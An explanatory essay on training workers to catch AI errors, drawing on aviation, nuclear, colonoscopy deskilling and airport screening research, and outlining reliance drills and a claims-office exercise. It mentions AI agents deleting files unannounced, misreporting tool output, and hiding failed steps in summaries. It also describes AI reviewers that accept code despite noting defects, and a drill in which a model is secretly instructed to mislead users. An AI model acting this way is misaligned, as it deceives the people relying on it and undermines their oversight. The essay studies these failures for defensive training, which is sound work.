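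Practising flying by hand only on quiet flights in good weather keeps the added risk low, but a real takeover may come in a storm with several instruments failing. Simulator sessions can cover these harder cases, and the FAA wants some of them to be unexpected. Its example is a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out, without flight directors, automatic thrust or guidance from air traffic control.

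Airlines differ widely in how much manual flying they allow. EASA found European policies ranging from full automation except during take-off and landing to switching it off whenever possible below a certain altitude. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) covers a survey of just over 20 airlines, in which respondents said pilots avoided flying by hand for fear of triggering alerts in their airline's flight-data monitoring. Less experienced pilots also tended to practise less, although they presumably need it most. EASA recommends using the same kind of monitoring to check whether manual flying is making flights less precise, so airlines need to collect the data without making pilots afraid to practise.

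Nobody has established how much practice is enough. The FAA advises airlines against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless they have scientific evidence for the number. The kind of practice matters too. A pilot who switches off the autopilot but follows the flight director mainly practises hand control, and Casner and colleagues doubt that this keeps even instrument reading sharp. To practise knowing what comes next, the pilot has to navigate without the computer. Simpler, less expensive computer-based simulators may be good enough for practising mental skills.

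### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines what happened when doctors who had become used to such a tool worked without it.

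The researchers studied four Polish centres that introduced the AI at the end of 2021. After that, the date of each colonoscopy determined whether the AI was used. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after, excluding each centre's first 100 procedures after the introduction. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

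Before the doctors had the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. After they began using it, their rate when working without it was 22.4%. This drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. The drop was much larger for the five female doctors (37.5% to 22.4%) than for the 14 male doctors (25.2% to 22.4%), whose drop could easily be due to chance.

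Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, says doctors may have been more rushed or tired. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues still found the drop after adjusting for age and sex, but they did not know the reason for the examination for more than a third of patients.

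The results from the days with AI make these explanations more plausible. Earlier trials had found that AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points on average, so one might have expected a rate of around 36%. The rate was 25.3%, no better than before AI was introduced. Something such as a heavier workload may have lowered detection both with and without AI, or the doctors may have become less attentive in general. Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because using it had already made the doctors in those trials worse at working unassisted.

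Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. An experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite found that doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI helped them. If they kept that habit when working without AI, they would miss more adenomas even though they still knew what one looks like. In that case, reminding them to search the whole picture might help more than retraining.

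These doctors also did 47% of the 1,382 procedures in the later period without AI. If the AI did cause the drop, regular work without it was not enough to prevent it. Unaided practice may need to include feedback on what the person missed, which an ordinary day without AI doesn't provide.

A longer study in Japan found no such decline. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors performed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, some with AI and some without. In procedures without AI, doctors who started with high detection rates continued to improve, and those who started with low rates did not change significantly. The study did not assign patients at random. Doctors may also improve over three years through experience, which could hide some harm from the AI.

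The detection rate may be a poor measure of skill. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, points out that doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often without AI. The letter suggests that the AI drew their attention to trivial growths. But the group examined without AI may by chance have included more patients with advanced disease, even though the groups were well matched on the characteristics the researchers recorded.

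The two studies don't settle whether AI makes experienced doctors worse at colonoscopy. The Polish result justifies a randomised trial, as Budzyń and colleagues recommend, but it is weak evidence about what will happen in other jobs.

### Losing a skill and never learning it

The pilots in Casner's study and the doctors in Poland had learned to work without automation before they came to rely on it. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold if airlines teach new pilots less hand-flying. A new programmer or doctor who has AI from the first day may have no earlier skill to fall back on. Ong and colleagues call this "never skilling", to distinguish it from deskilling.

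*The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (Qadir and Mumtaz, 2026) describes a study from the Wharton business school in which students who used generative AI did better while practising, but 17% worse in exams without it, than students who had never used it. A teacher who looked only at the practice work would have thought the AI was helping them learn. The students were learning new material, so the study is weak evidence about whether experienced professionals would forget what they already know.

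Losing a skill and never learning it call for different training. Experienced staff need occasional unaided practice, with feedback, on the parts of the job that fade fastest. New staff need to do enough of the work themselves at the start, including routine tasks that the AI could do faster, because a refresher course is little use to people who never learned the skill. Ong and colleagues suggest restricting trainees' access to AI until they have reached basic competence. This would slow new staff down, and they would spend time on some skills they may never need. An employer could limit the lost time by concentrating on the skills needed to check the AI's work or to carry on when it is unavailable.

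Ong and colleagues also propose that doctors handle a minimum number of cases without AI and that hospitals use the results to detect declining skill. For colonoscopy, this would be very slow with ordinary cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% in one doctor, a hospital would need about 820 unaided procedures before the fall and 820 after it. The doctors in the Polish study averaged 42 and 34 procedures.

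A test on recorded cases with known answers would need far fewer cases, because the examiner could include as many hard-to-spot adenomas as necessary and give every doctor the same ones. Britain already regularly tests the people who grade eye scans in its diabetic screening programme. Experienced staff should take their first test before the AI arrives, because a decline can be detected only by comparison with an earlier score. New staff have no earlier score, so their employer has to set a standard for unaided work and check that they reach it.

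## Does the comparison with AI tools hold?

Malfunction training grew up in industries where regulators license the staff, manufacturers document the equipment, and a second instrument usually exists to check the first. An employer who copies it for programmers, lawyers or doctors who use AI tools is assuming that similar conditions hold for them. Written out, the argument has six premises:

1. Somebody can list the important failures in advance.
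2. The system people practise on is the one they use at work.
3. Users have independent evidence that can expose an error.
4. A capable fallback exists.
5. Failures are rare and distinct, so people don't learn to handle them on the job.
6. Someone can require the practice and pay for it.

If all six hold, practice with deliberate failures should help people who use AI tools much as it helps pilots and operators. If one doesn't hold, some practice could still be worthwhile, but the employer would have to drop or change part of the training.

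### The dispute over the autopilot metaphor

In *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (2023), Microsoft researchers Sellen and Horvitz made an early case for learning from aviation. They noted that airlines inject faults in simulators to keep pilots able to diagnose problems and fly by hand, and warned that AI users might lose similar skills. Ong and colleagues, three of whom work in Lufthansa's flight safety department, go further by proposing simulations in which a clinical AI fails, so that doctors practise when to trust, question and override it. They also suggest unannounced "surprise breaks" from AI. Their precedent is a drill that some cataract surgeons do for a rare complication, although hospitals mostly run it ad hoc.

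In *AI in medicine vs. aviation*, the physician Arthur Lazarus (2026) disagrees with a popular version of the comparison. He is responding to a doctor whose plane had landed itself in fog and who wondered when machines would handle the hardest diagnoses the same way. He argues that automatic landing works because the runway is fixed, the physics is predictable, and strict rules govern when pilots may use it. In medicine, people may not even agree on the goal. And if an AI system misses a cancer, it is unclear whether the doctor, the hospital or the company that trained the system is responsible.

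The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Like Lazarus, Ong and colleagues reject the autopilot as a model, and they prefer a "digital copilot", with the doctor in command. Lazarus ends by recommending a different aviation analogy, the pilot who knows when to trust the instruments and when to question them. Malfunction training is meant to produce that kind of pilot. He objects to handing decisions to a machine, which leaves open whether doctors should practise catching its mistakes.

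The disputed goals he describes do limit what they can practise. An examiner needs a right answer to score against, so exercises will tend to use problems that have one, and many of a doctor's hardest decisions have no right answer.

### 1. Somebody can list the important failures

Aircraft automation has stated limits. Ong and colleagues give the example of automatic landing, which pilots may not use above a maximum crosswind. Standard alerts can also warn the crew when a system is nearing its limits. A language model has no comparable limits or alerts.

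The problem is worse with AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that nobody can list all of an agent's possible failures, because developers build agents to work flexibly without step-by-step instructions. An agent might delete files without mentioning it, misreport what another program returned, or write a summary that hides a failed step.

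But aviation's lists of malfunctions were never complete either. In *If You Believe the Hype, We Should All Be Looking for Work*, Lutat, a Boeing 777 pilot, discusses the roboticist Missy Cummings's remark that AI failures are hard to predict. He thinks this is equally true of flight-deck automation. The 737 MAX supports his view, because Boeing had listed unwanted MCAS activation as a hazard but did not foresee what the crew would experience.

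Airlines that use evidence-based training group malfunctions by the demands they place on the crew, and an employer could group AI errors in a similar way. A reader has to open the source to catch an invented quotation, and has to know what should have been there to catch an omission. A wrong assumption about a customer may be obvious only to someone who knows that customer. If an agent starts deleting records, somebody has to stop it quickly.

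The experiments in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) show how much these demands can differ, although the reviewers were AI models. The researchers planted one bug in each of several short programs. Some were textbook mistakes, such as a wrong rule for leap years. Others broke an industry convention. For example, one program called for aircraft maintenance only when the aircraft had reached its limits on both hours and cycles, when either should have been enough, and nothing in the code shows that this is wrong. Detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how obscure the convention was. Each experiment used only five programs, so the exact rates mean little. Still, a person who had practised only on textbook mistakes would probably be just as unprepared for the maintenance bug.

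Grouping errors also has the same weakness as in aviation, because nobody has shown that practice with one error in a group helps with the others. An employer can still make a useful list of demands, but it will probably have gaps.

### 2. The system people practise on is the one they use

When a nuclear plant replaces its alarm system, its owner has to change the simulator to match. AI tools change much faster. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed programmers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. Three major new models came out in the last eight months of that period, and the company dropped one of its two main AI coding tools. Its usage records did not include which model a programmer was using. An employee who practised every six months, as airline pilots do, would have faced a different model at nearly every session.

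Even a better model can make old practice misleading. Suppose a tool used to invent court cases, and its users learned to look up every case it cited. The next version cites only real cases but sometimes leaves out one that goes against the client. Users who look up each citation will find nothing wrong and may become more confident in the answer. This is a form of negative training, and it can happen even if no one at the company using the tool chose to change anything. Digital Matters' *How to Pin AI Model Versions So Your CMS Plugins Keep Working* (2026) explains that software can call a model by a fixed version name or by an alias, and that the model an alias refers to can change. A company that uses fixed names can at least choose when to switch, and update its exercises first.

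In another respect, AI tools are easier to simulate than a plant's real control software, which instructors may not be able to make fail. An AI tool's output is often a document, so an instructor can save a real one, change a number, and show it to staff in the window where they normally read such documents. Everyone then sees the same error, and the fidelity is nearly perfect.

Seeding an error works less well in a conversation. If a participant asks "are you sure?", a live model may correct the error, while a recording can't answer. If an agent takes fifty steps, an instructor who changes the third would have to make the other forty-seven consistent with it.

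The premise holds for checking documents if someone reviews the exercises after each change of model. Some habits, such as opening the source, should stay useful through many versions, but knowing which mistakes a particular model tends to make may be useful for only a few months.

### 3. Users have independent evidence of an error

The crew of Air France 447 lost their airspeed readings but still had displays of attitude and thrust. Someone who receives an AI summary of a 200-page contract can likewise check it against the contract. But if the summary is there to save people from reading the contract, probably nobody will check.

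Research on AI users suggests that this is common. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites evidence that people rely on an AI more when checking its output takes more effort. Mitchell and colleagues describe several shortcuts. Some users treat a citation as a sign that the statement is accurate. Experienced programmers may assume that an agent will do what its plan says, or that code is correct because it passes its tests. If the agent also wrote the tests, they may contain the same misunderstanding as the code.

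Asking the AI to explain itself is a poor substitute for other evidence. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged whether AI-generated answers about a document were right. Some had only the document, some also had passages that a search program had retrieved from it, and some had an explanation written by an AI. Passages and explanations both made people faster, but people with explanations relied more on the answers and caught fewer of the wrong ones. The retrieved passages were a good compromise for simple checks, and the full document may be better for complex ones. When the same model writes the answer and the explanation, their agreement doesn't show that the answer is right, just as the gauge and the plant computer can't confirm each other's readings when they share a pressure sensor.

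#### When the checker has the same blind spots

A company might instead have a second AI check the first. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses an older result from software engineering to show when this fails. For a given task *x*, let *b*(*x*) be the chance that the first system makes an error and *t*(*x*) the chance that the checker misses it. Averaged over all tasks, the chance that an error gets past both is:

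P(escape) = E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*)

Here E is the average and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the checker tends to miss errors on the tasks where the first system tends to make them. Multiplying the two average failure rates leaves out the covariance.

Suppose half of the tasks are easy and half are hard. The AI makes errors on 2% of the easy tasks and 18% of the hard ones, or 10% overall. The checker misses 10% of errors on easy tasks and 70% on hard ones, an average of 40%. In total, 6.4% of outputs will contain an undetected error. Multiplying the averages gives only 4%, because it ignores that most errors occur on the hard tasks, where the checker misses more of them.

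The same problem can distort an exercise. If an examiner spread seeded errors evenly over these easy and hard tasks, the checker would miss 40% of them, but it misses 64% of the errors the AI actually makes. This applies to human checkers too, so seeded errors should resemble the tool's own mistakes as closely as possible.

Using another company's model may not help much if both models learned from similar data. Ghanem cites two 2026 studies in which separately generated programs often failed on the same inputs, as programs by different human programmers did in a well-known earlier experiment. Conventional tools, such as automated testing programs, are more independent for the kinds of fault they cover. A person can also be independent, but Ghanem points out that people lose that independence if they read the AI's verdict before forming their own view.

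In many offices, the evidence exists but people have no time or reason to look at it. Training can't fix that by itself. If an employer teaches staff to open the sources but gives them only two minutes for each document, the training is mostly wasted.

### 4. A capable fallback exists

A pilot who switches off the autopilot can usually still fly the aircraft. In late 2026, AI often finishes software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so a programmer who switches it off may still be able to do the work, but much more slowly.

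In June 2025, the chief technology officer of the company that He and colleagues studied set a goal of doubling output with AI within a year, measured by the number of pull requests, which are packages of proposed code changes. The study's data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

| | Before | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
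| Pull requests written by AI | almost none | about 90% |
| Pull requests reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests reviewed by an AI | about 19% | about 84% |

If the AI became unavailable and developers went back to their old pace, about half of the work would go undone. The evidence on lost skills makes it uncertain whether they could still work at that pace.

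People were also checking less, yet the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. Perhaps the AI's code was good, or the AI reviewers caught the errors, or human reviewers had never caught many. Reversals are also a crude measure, because a security hole can go unnoticed for years. After developers adopted AI, bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the bugs were old or new. The study is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it doesn't show whether the remaining human reviewers would catch a serious error.

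#### Whether reviewers catch errors

Tests in which researchers know which of the AI's answers are wrong provide better evidence on this point, and the results are discouraging. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated breast X-rays with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly. Part of the gap arises because right suggestions helped. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in another simulated study, with 223 health professionals, wrong advice pushed accuracy below what people achieved with no advice.

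In the radiology experiment, 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong, which is probably more than a hospital would tolerate from a real product. If errors were rarer, radiologists might be even less alert to them.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) measured how often people are right when an AI is wrong. More than 420 people recruited online answered questions that tested knowledge, careful reading and the detection of deception. The AI, GPT-5-mini, got 68.9% of the questions right, while the majority answer among a few people was right on 49.9%. People were right on less than a third of the questions the AI got wrong, or 8.9% of all questions. Seeing the AI's two most likely answers helped people mainly when one of those answers was right. The participants were members of the public, so specialists should do better in their own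 field. GPT-5-mini is also much weaker than the best models of late 2026, which make fewer mistakes, and those mistakes are probably harder to catch.

Some AI researchers no longer try to read everything their models produce. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes an OpenAI researcher who says that staff have to ask a second copy of the company's model to read what the first one produced. The researcher recalls that people still read the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

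#### Using another AI, or stopping

A second AI may well be the best fallback for much of this work. In a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, automated systems found 54 of 63 planted security flaws with no human help, as Ghanem reports. But somebody has to read what the second AI writes. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on code changes that looked plausible but were wrong. One small model accepted 28 of the wrong changes even though it had described the defect in 16 of those reviews, possibly because it treated the missing behaviour as not required by the task. A manager who looked only at the verdicts would have approved all 28 changes, despite the reviews giving reason to question more than half of them.

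Unlike pilots, most office workers can also stop what they are doing. A bank can send a report a day late, and a programmer can restore yesterday's version. So the fallback to practise is stopping the tool, finding out what it has already affected, and doing only the urgent part by hand. Ghanem similarly identifies three jobs that machines can't take over from people: deciding what the system should do, answering for the result, and halting it as a last resort.

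For the most capable tools, this premise is the weakest of the six. Unaided practice can keep a doctor able to read a scan, but it can't enable a team of ten to match what they produced last week with several hundred agents.

### 5. Failures are rare and distinct

Airlines simulate engine failures because most pilots will never have one in service. Many AI errors are far more common. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports a survey of 380 law students in which 42.1% said they had come across invented court cases in AI answers several times, and another 36.8% said occasionally. On a set of 60 legal problems, three AI tools gave 4, 9 and 19 confident wrong answers.

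Students who had come across more invented cases also tended to check more. Perhaps bad experiences had taught them to be careful, in which case ordinary use already provides some of the practice that an exercise would. But students who check more will also find more invented cases, and a survey at one point in time can't distinguish between these explanations.

For errors this frequent, a simulated emergency is probably the wrong tool. A manager could learn more by having an expert check a random sample of finished work. The errors are also often less clear-cut than an engine failure. One examiner might pass a summary that gives slightly too much weight to one side of a dispute, while another might fail it.

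The premise becomes more accurate as tools improve. Suppose a person uses 20 AI answers every working day. If one in 50 is seriously wrong, the person encounters an error every two or three days. If one in 5,000 is, it happens about once a year, and by then the person may have stopped looking for errors. Exercises make the most sense for these rare errors, especially if they could do great harm.

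#### One cause, many users

Air France 447 had three sets of speed probes so that a single fault would not mislead the crew. Ice probably blocked all three, because they were in the same air and had the same weakness. People who use the same AI model are in a similar position. Ghanem points out that two entirely separate organisations can have the same blind spots because they license the same model.

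Suppose 1,000 employees each ask an AI tool one question a day, and 1% of the answers are wrong. If the errors are unrelated, about ten people get a wrong answer on a typical day, and a colleague who asks the same question will usually get a right one. If all the errors have a common cause, such as a faulty update, there might be no errors for 99 days and 1,000 on the hundredth. The average is the same, but on that day any colleague an employee checks with will confirm the mistake.

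An AI tool failure that affects many people at once also overloads their backup. A lawyer whose tool is down can ask a colleague for help, but if the tool is down for the whole firm, every colleague is busy too. Airline and nuclear training mostly tests one crew at a time, so it offers little guidance on such failures. To prepare for them, an employer would have to run some exercises for a whole department.

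### 6. Someone can require the practice and pay for it

A pilot who skips recurrent training can't fly passengers, so airlines pay for it. EASA's example of 48 simulator hours over three years comes to 16 hours a year. For an office worker with a 1,800-hour working year, that would be 0.9% of working time. In a company of 1,000 people, it would add up to almost nine full-time jobs. That much training is reasonable where errors could kill someone or ruin the company, but hard to justify for people who use AI to draft routine emails.

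Few rules require anything similar for AI users. Bodkin and colleagues note that when US bank regulators revised their guidance on managing model risk in 2026, they left out generative AI and AI agents on the grounds that these technologies are new and changing rapidly. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their abilities and limits, but it doesn't specify how well. A nuclear operator's licence certifies knowledge of a machine whose principles engineers understand thoroughly. Nobody could test users as rigorously on a large language model, because even its developers can't fully explain its behaviour.

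Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits", which would examine people on their own work instead. Independent auditors would choose a piece of AI-assisted research at an AI company and have the staff responsible for it answer questions without AI help. If the staff didn't understand the work well enough, the research would stop until they did. This avoids the problem of setting an examination on the model itself. The audits are still only a proposal, and an AI company that adopted them alone would slow down while its competitors did not.

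Employers may also have reasons to avoid such practice. The company in He and colleagues' study measured success by the number of pull requests, so time spent on careful review didn't count. Mitchell and colleagues want employers to remove targets that discourage checking. They also acknowledge that planting errors to see who catches them is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could later use the results to judge performance. Staff who expect that might learn to spot the tests and ignore everything else. Airlines have had a similar problem with flight-data monitoring.

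AI exercises can be much cheaper than simulator sessions. Nobody has to build a replica or book it months ahead, and an hour every three months would take about 0.2% of working time. Employers don't need a regulator's permission to start with the few jobs where a missed error would do the most damage. Few will probably do so voluntarily, because the cost is immediate and they may never notice the accidents the exercises prevent.

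### Which practices carry over

The premises fail to different degrees, so an employer can adopt some of the industry's practices unchanged but should skip others.

| Practice in simulator training | Does it carry over? | What it means for AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Giving no sign that a failure is coming | Unchanged | A seeded error has to look like the rest of the tool's output |
| Fixing the right answer and the standard for passing beforehand | Unchanged | Exercises need tasks with an answer that experts accept |
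| Letting participants speak first in the debrief | Unchanged | The instructor can learn whether they missed the error or noticed it and kept quiet |
| Choosing failures from a list | With changes | The list groups errors by what they demand of the user |
| Keeping the simulator matched to the real system | With changes | Someone reviews the exercises after each change of model |
| Cross-checking instruments | With changes | Users first need an independent source and the time to read it |
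| Working without the automation | With changes | Staff practise stopping the tool and doing the urgent tasks by hand |
| Repeating the training at fixed intervals | With changes | The employer sets the hours according to the harm an error could do |
| Building a full-scope replica | Not at all | The tool's ordinary window is enough |
| Relying on a licence to enforce the practice | Not at all | Most people who use AI tools have no licence that covers them |
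| Expecting one crew to take over the whole job at once | Not at all for the most capable tools | Staff can't match the output of the AI, so some work has to wait or go to another system |

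## Exercises for staff who use AI tools

An employer who wants staff to practise catching AI errors has to decide where the errors come from, who will see them, and what happens to someone who misses one. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) offers the most detailed plan. In a reliance drill, an investigator secretly puts mistakes into an AI tool's advice and checks whether the user rejects them.

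### The reliance drill

Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as trying to follow AI advice on a problem that the person would have solved more effectively alone. This is narrower than accepting a wrong answer, because the person might have got that problem wrong anyway. Their plan has five steps:

1. Decide what kind of mistake to introduce.
2. Weigh realism against the risk of real harm.
3. Run the drill.
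4. Check for harm, including harm to morale.
5. Correct any over-reliance.

In the main example, doctors use an AI tool to draft replies to patients' emails. About one draft in a thousand would contain a small but important medical error. The system would block outgoing emails during the drill, so the error could not reach a patient. A doctor who tried to send the faulty draft would learn of the mistake immediately. Doctors could suspend the drills if an email needed an urgent reply.

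The investigator can write the mistake by hand or give the AI model a hidden instruction to mislead the user. Hunter and colleagues tried such an instruction on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, with an exam question about a patient's heart sounds. The model usually chose the right answer, a hole between the heart's upper chambers, but with the hidden instruction it chose a narrowed valve and added a plausible explanation. Using a hidden instruction is quick and works for many subjects, but a model told to mislead may make different mistakes from the ones it makes by accident.

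The size of the mistake used in a drill depends on the job. If any error could ruin the work, a small one is enough. If speed also matters, managers have to decide how large an error must be to outweigh the time the tool saves. If they can't, the investigator can use a range of errors and treat a missed gross error as a stronger sign of over-reliance than a missed subtle one.

An unannounced drill during normal work gives the most realistic result, but it is dangerous where decisions are urgent or irreversible. For nuclear command and control, Hunter and colleagues allow drills only in a separate training environment. Someone who fails a drill would first get a warning, then a training course if the problem continued. If many people failed, the employer would have to change the work by adding safeguards or even removing the tool.

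Hunter and colleagues have not tested whether any of this reduces over-reliance. They outline a trial in which about 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 hard questions in an hour. One group would work without AI, a second would use AI, and a third would use AI and also get one or two drill questions with feedback. The trial would show whether the drill reduced over-reliance without making students reject good advice, but not whether the effect lasted beyond that hour.

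### Would the person do better alone?

A reliance drill makes sense only if the person would do better than the impaired tool. Suppose an examiner makes the tool give wrong diagnoses in 100 cases, and a doctor accepts 30 of them. If the doctor would have misdiagnosed 15 of those 30 cases without AI, only the other 15 show over-reliance. The examiner can estimate how many the doctor would have misdiagnosed by having similar doctors work through the same cases without the tool.

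The condition is harder to meet with a very capable tool. The examiner can always make the tool worse than the person by adding a gross error, such as a dose ten times too large. But a very capable tool rarely makes such errors, so practice in catching them may not help much with the errors it does make. If the examiner adds a subtle, realistic error instead, the person might not have done better without the tool.

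Checking work can be much easier than doing it. A programmer who would need a month to write a program may be able to see in an hour that it deletes the wrong files. For this kind of work, it is more useful to ask whether the person could have found the error with the time and evidence available than whether they could have done the work themselves. An examiner can test this by telling a few colleagues that the output contains an error and asking them to find it. If none of them can, missing the error is little evidence of anyone's reliance on AI.

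### What Ong and colleagues propose for hospitals

In a 2026 article in *npj Digital Medicine*, Ong and colleagues propose simulated AI failures, unannounced breaks from AI and a minimum number of unaided cases. They also suggest that hospitals track how often doctors agree with the AI.

If a hospital knows how accurate an AI tool is, the rate at which doctors agree with it can reveal over-reliance. A high rate alone doesn't prove over-reliance, because a good doctor and a good tool should usually agree. But suppose later tests show that the tool was right in 95% of cases, and the doctors agreed with it in 99%. The tool was wrong in 5% of cases and the doctors disagreed with it in only 1%, so they agreed with at least four-fifths of its errors.

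Having doctors work some cases without the tool can reveal changes in the tool as well as lost skill. If their results on those cases stay the same but they start to disagree with the tool more often, the tool may have changed.

Ong and colleagues also recommend structured debriefs about decisions made with AI, and describe a rule from aviation that would suit many AI tools. A pilot who no longer understands what the automation is doing reduces it step by step, or switches it off, until the situation is clear again. An office could do the same with an AI agent by first requiring approval for each action, then limiting it to writing drafts, and finally turning it off.

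The unannounced breaks from AI are the riskiest proposal. If doctors find fewer growths in unassisted colonoscopies after getting used to AI, as the Polish study suggests, a surprise break could give that day's patients worse care. Using recorded cases would avoid this risk, but doctors would know they were being tested. Ong and colleagues report no trial of these measures, and they don't specify how often the breaks should happen or who could refuse one.

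### What employers have tried

Hospitals, control rooms, air traffic control centres and offices may have run such exercises in 2025 and 2026, but none seems to have published results by early December 2026. The Pakistani trial described earlier put errors into the AI advice that doctors received, but it did so to test them after their training, not to give them practice.

The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) found that 20 of 22 studies of how people rely on AI used lay users or crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. These participants may put in little effort, and they lack a professional's knowledge and responsibilities, so their results are a weak guide to how an experienced nurse or claims handler would respond to a seeded error.

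Some AI training includes no simulated failures. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) describes three-hour sessions in which groups of up to seven discuss written cases, identify ethical problems and choose remedies. In pilot sessions, participants had trouble connecting the problems they found to the standard ethical requirements. The sessions are useful for people who design or review AI systems, but participants don't have to notice that an AI tool has just given them a wrong answer.

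### Fictitious weapons in real luggage

Airports have much more experience with seeded errors. Their system, threat image projection, adds a saved X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who sees something suspicious presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was fictitious. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without it; otherwise, staff examine the bag further.

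The fictitious items appear in about 1–4% of bags. Real bombs are so rare that a screener may never see one, and people are more likely to miss things they rarely encounter. The system gives screeners more items to find and feedback on their performance. Users of a reliable AI tool have a similar problem, since they rarely encounter its errors.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the scores measure anything useful, using about 1.2 million of these tests taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years.

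One question was how many tests it takes to distinguish good screeners from lucky ones. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. At 0, the scores are pure chance, and at 1 they contain no chance at all. If a set of tests has reliability *r*, a set *k* times as long should have:

reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

This formula fitted the airport's data. About 100 tests per person gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as the average screener caught less than 90% of the items. If nearly all screeners catch nearly every item, their scores are too similar to tell them apart. Fictitious items appeared in 2.9% of bags, so a screener would have to inspect about 3,450 bags to complete 100 tests.

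A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a rough first indication. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if the score has consequences for the person. By the formula, reaching 0.8 would take about 170 tests and reaching 0.9 about 390. Such consequences are common, since European Union rules require extra training for screeners who score below a certain level and some airports reward or penalise staff for their results.

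The researchers also compared the scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past 474 of the screeners. The scores predicted which screeners would catch the items. Earlier evidence was less clear, with a 2017 study finding a modest correlation of 0.31 in one data set and none in another. The new study is good evidence that fictitious items can measure how well people detect real ones, at least with enough tests, but it did not test whether the system makes screeners better.

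The version of the system that adds items to images of passengers' bags counts hits and misses but not false alarms, which is a weakness that matters for AI exercises. Systems that show whole saved images can also count false alarms, because they can include harmless bags.

The other weakness is that some of the images look fake. In a 2022 study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners at one airport thought about a third of the cabin-baggage images contained visible flaws and looked unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that this could make the system less effective. A screener might learn to recognise a badly inserted picture instead of a gun.

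The screeners in Buser's study averaged about 1,650 tests each, and few office workers could take that many. A doctor who reviewed 20 AI-drafted emails a day would get a drill about every 50 working days if one email in a thousand contained a planted error. Reaching 100 drills would take more than 20 years.

### An exercise in a claims office

Employers can fit more practice into less time by using a training copy of the system. For example, an insurance company might have an AI tool that reads home-insurance claims, summarises the documents and recommends a payment. Ten claims handlers approve each recommendation, change it or refer it to their team leader. They could spend an afternoon practising on a copy that contains old claims with the names removed and can't pay anyone or send letters.

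The exercise has three objectives. Handlers should check the tool's recommendations against the documents, the team should notice when errors form a pattern, and the team should keep processing urgent claims when the tool is unavailable. Each part of the exercise simulates a different failure.

| | Plausible wrong answers | Gradual drift | Outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the instructor does | Seeds 30 errors among 120 recommendations | Lowers water-damage estimates by 3% each simulated week | Turns the tool off with 40 claims waiting |
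| Clues | Policies, invoices and repair reports in the files | Builders' invoices, more disputes, falling average payments | An error message and the bank's payment record |
| Critical task | Reject the one wrong refusal of emergency housing in each handler's set | Stop using the tool for water damage by the end of week five | Arrange help for four urgent claims within an hour |

In the first part, each handler gets 12 recommendations, nine correct and three wrong. One wrong recommendation is to pay €8,400 for a burst pipe. The summary quotes the right clause of the policy, and the sum matches the invoice. But the summary leaves out the plumber's report, so a handler has to open the report to find that the pipe had been leaking slowly for months, which the policy doesn't cover.

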